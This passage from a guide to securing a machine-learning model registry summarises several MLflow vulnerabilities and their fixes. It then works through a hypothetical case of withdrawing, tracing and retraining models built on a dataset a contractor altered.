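OSV's *CVE-2026-2651* (2026), an entry in a public vulnerability database, describes the most direct threat to stored models. When MLflow's artefact-serving mode was on, a user could overwrite other users' files because the program did not check permissions for one type of upload. An attacker could use this to replace an approved model with one that ran malicious code. The entry lists 3.10.0 as the fixed version but also lists 3.10.1 as affected, so a cautious administrator would install a version later than 3.10.1.

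Two other flaws had a similar cause. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-94* (2026) describes how users could download models they had no permission to see, and Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-2734* (2026) describes how any logged-in user could list every model version. In all three cases, the software did not apply the access rights, even if an administrator had set them correctly.

The other three could give outsiders a way in:

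- MITRE's *CVE-2026-64849* (2026) concerns a function that anyone could use without logging in to make the server contact internal systems and return their answers. Version 3.15.0 fixed it. The record links to CISA's catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited.
- Zero Day Initiative's *MLflow Use of Default Password Authentication Bypass Vulnerability* (2026) reports a default administrator password in a settings file. An attacker who used it could run code as the administrator. The advisory, updated in October, gives 3.16.1 as the fixed version.
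- *MLflow < 3.17.0* (2026), a security scanner's listing, names a flaw published on 27 October that allows code execution when MLflow loads a third-party scorer.

An insurer that stopped updating at 3.15.0 would still have had the last two. It should keep the registry off the public internet, change default passwords and treat updates as urgent.

It should also assume that another flaw exists. If the signed approvals and their digests are stored in a separate system, someone who overwrites Q in MLflow cannot make the new file pass the check at deployment. Staff should have only the rights their work requires. Most need to read models, a few need to upload them, and hardly anyone needs to delete them.

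Audit logs should record every upload, download, approval, exception, moved alias and change of access rights. The registry should send them to a system that its own administrators cannot edit. Some events should trigger an immediate alert, such as an approval by the uploader or a digest mismatch on a server. The download records will also be useful if the insurer has to withdraw a model.

### Withdrawing the models trained on D

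Six months after F went into use, the insurer learns that the contractor altered D. The test with changed firm names had missed it, perhaps because the effect depended on a type of damage absent from the test claims. Suppose that by now the insurer has trained three models on D, called F, G and H, and made a 4-bit and an 8-bit copy of each. The number of affected versions is:

3 fine-tuned models + 3 × 2 copies = 9

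A search of the lineage graph should find all nine. But an engineer trained H in a notebook before the insurer required complete records, and H has no link to D:

| Fine-tuned model | Copies | Link to D | Result of the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| F | Q (4-bit), F-8 (8-bit) | Recorded | 3 versions found |
| G | G-4, G-8 | Recorded | 3 versions found |
| H | H-4, H-8 | Missing | 3 versions missed |

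The graph should contain nine links, three from D to the fine-tuned models and six from those models to their copies. The missing link from D to H hides a third of the affected versions, because H's two copies can be reached only through H. A missing link between H and H-4 would have hidden only one version. The insurer should therefore check dataset links first when looking for gaps in its records.

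To find H, the security team also searches for every model with no recorded dataset and treats each as affected until somebody shows otherwise. It then checks the storage logs to see which training jobs read D, because the weights are of little help in identifying a model's training data.

**Blocking.** The team marks D and all nine versions as withdrawn, so that no server can start them. If the team left D unmarked, an automatic training job could produce a tenth affected model that night. One person should be able to block a model immediately, although approving one takes two people. A mistaken block wastes some hours of work, but the team can reverse it through the normal approval process.

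**Finding deployments.** The block stops only new servers, so the team looks for those already running by comparing the nine digests with its deployment records, the files on its servers and the download logs. The team may have to do some of this by hand, because Nirujan and colleagues found that existing tools rarely connect what happens to a model in use with its lineage and the people responsible for it. LiteLLM's users faced the same problem in March, and its developers published scripts that searched old build logs for the malicious versions.

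The claims department can replace each running copy with an older model or return to manual processing. Before using an older model, it should check that model's lineage, because an earlier version of D may already have contained altered claims.

**Notifying users.** The insurer notifies claims handlers, the teams that built programs around the nine versions and the smaller company that licensed Q. The notice should list the digests and explain what the models may get wrong. The insurer should also review past decisions on claims from the repair firm, because withdrawing Q does not correct them.

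People also need to know what they can safely use instead. LiteLLM's developers computed the digests of its recent releases, searched the releases for signs of the malware and compared them with the source code. They then published a list of the clean versions. The insurer can do the same for models that were not trained on D.

The data team restores the altered claims from the original files and saves the result as version 8 of D. Engineers then retrain from P, even though starting from F would be quicker, because further training on clean data does not reliably remove what F learned. The three new models and their six copies all need the full set of checks and a test for the contractor's changes.

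The team should move the nine versions, version 7 of D, and the logs and approvals to quarantine, where only investigators can read them, rather than deleting them. Investigators may need this evidence to work out which claims the contractor changed, and the insurer may need it in court. A lawyer should decide how long the team may keep the customers' data.

Finally, somebody adds the missing link from D to H and notes that it comes from the storage logs, not from the original training record. If another fault turns up in version 7 of D, the search will find all nine versions.
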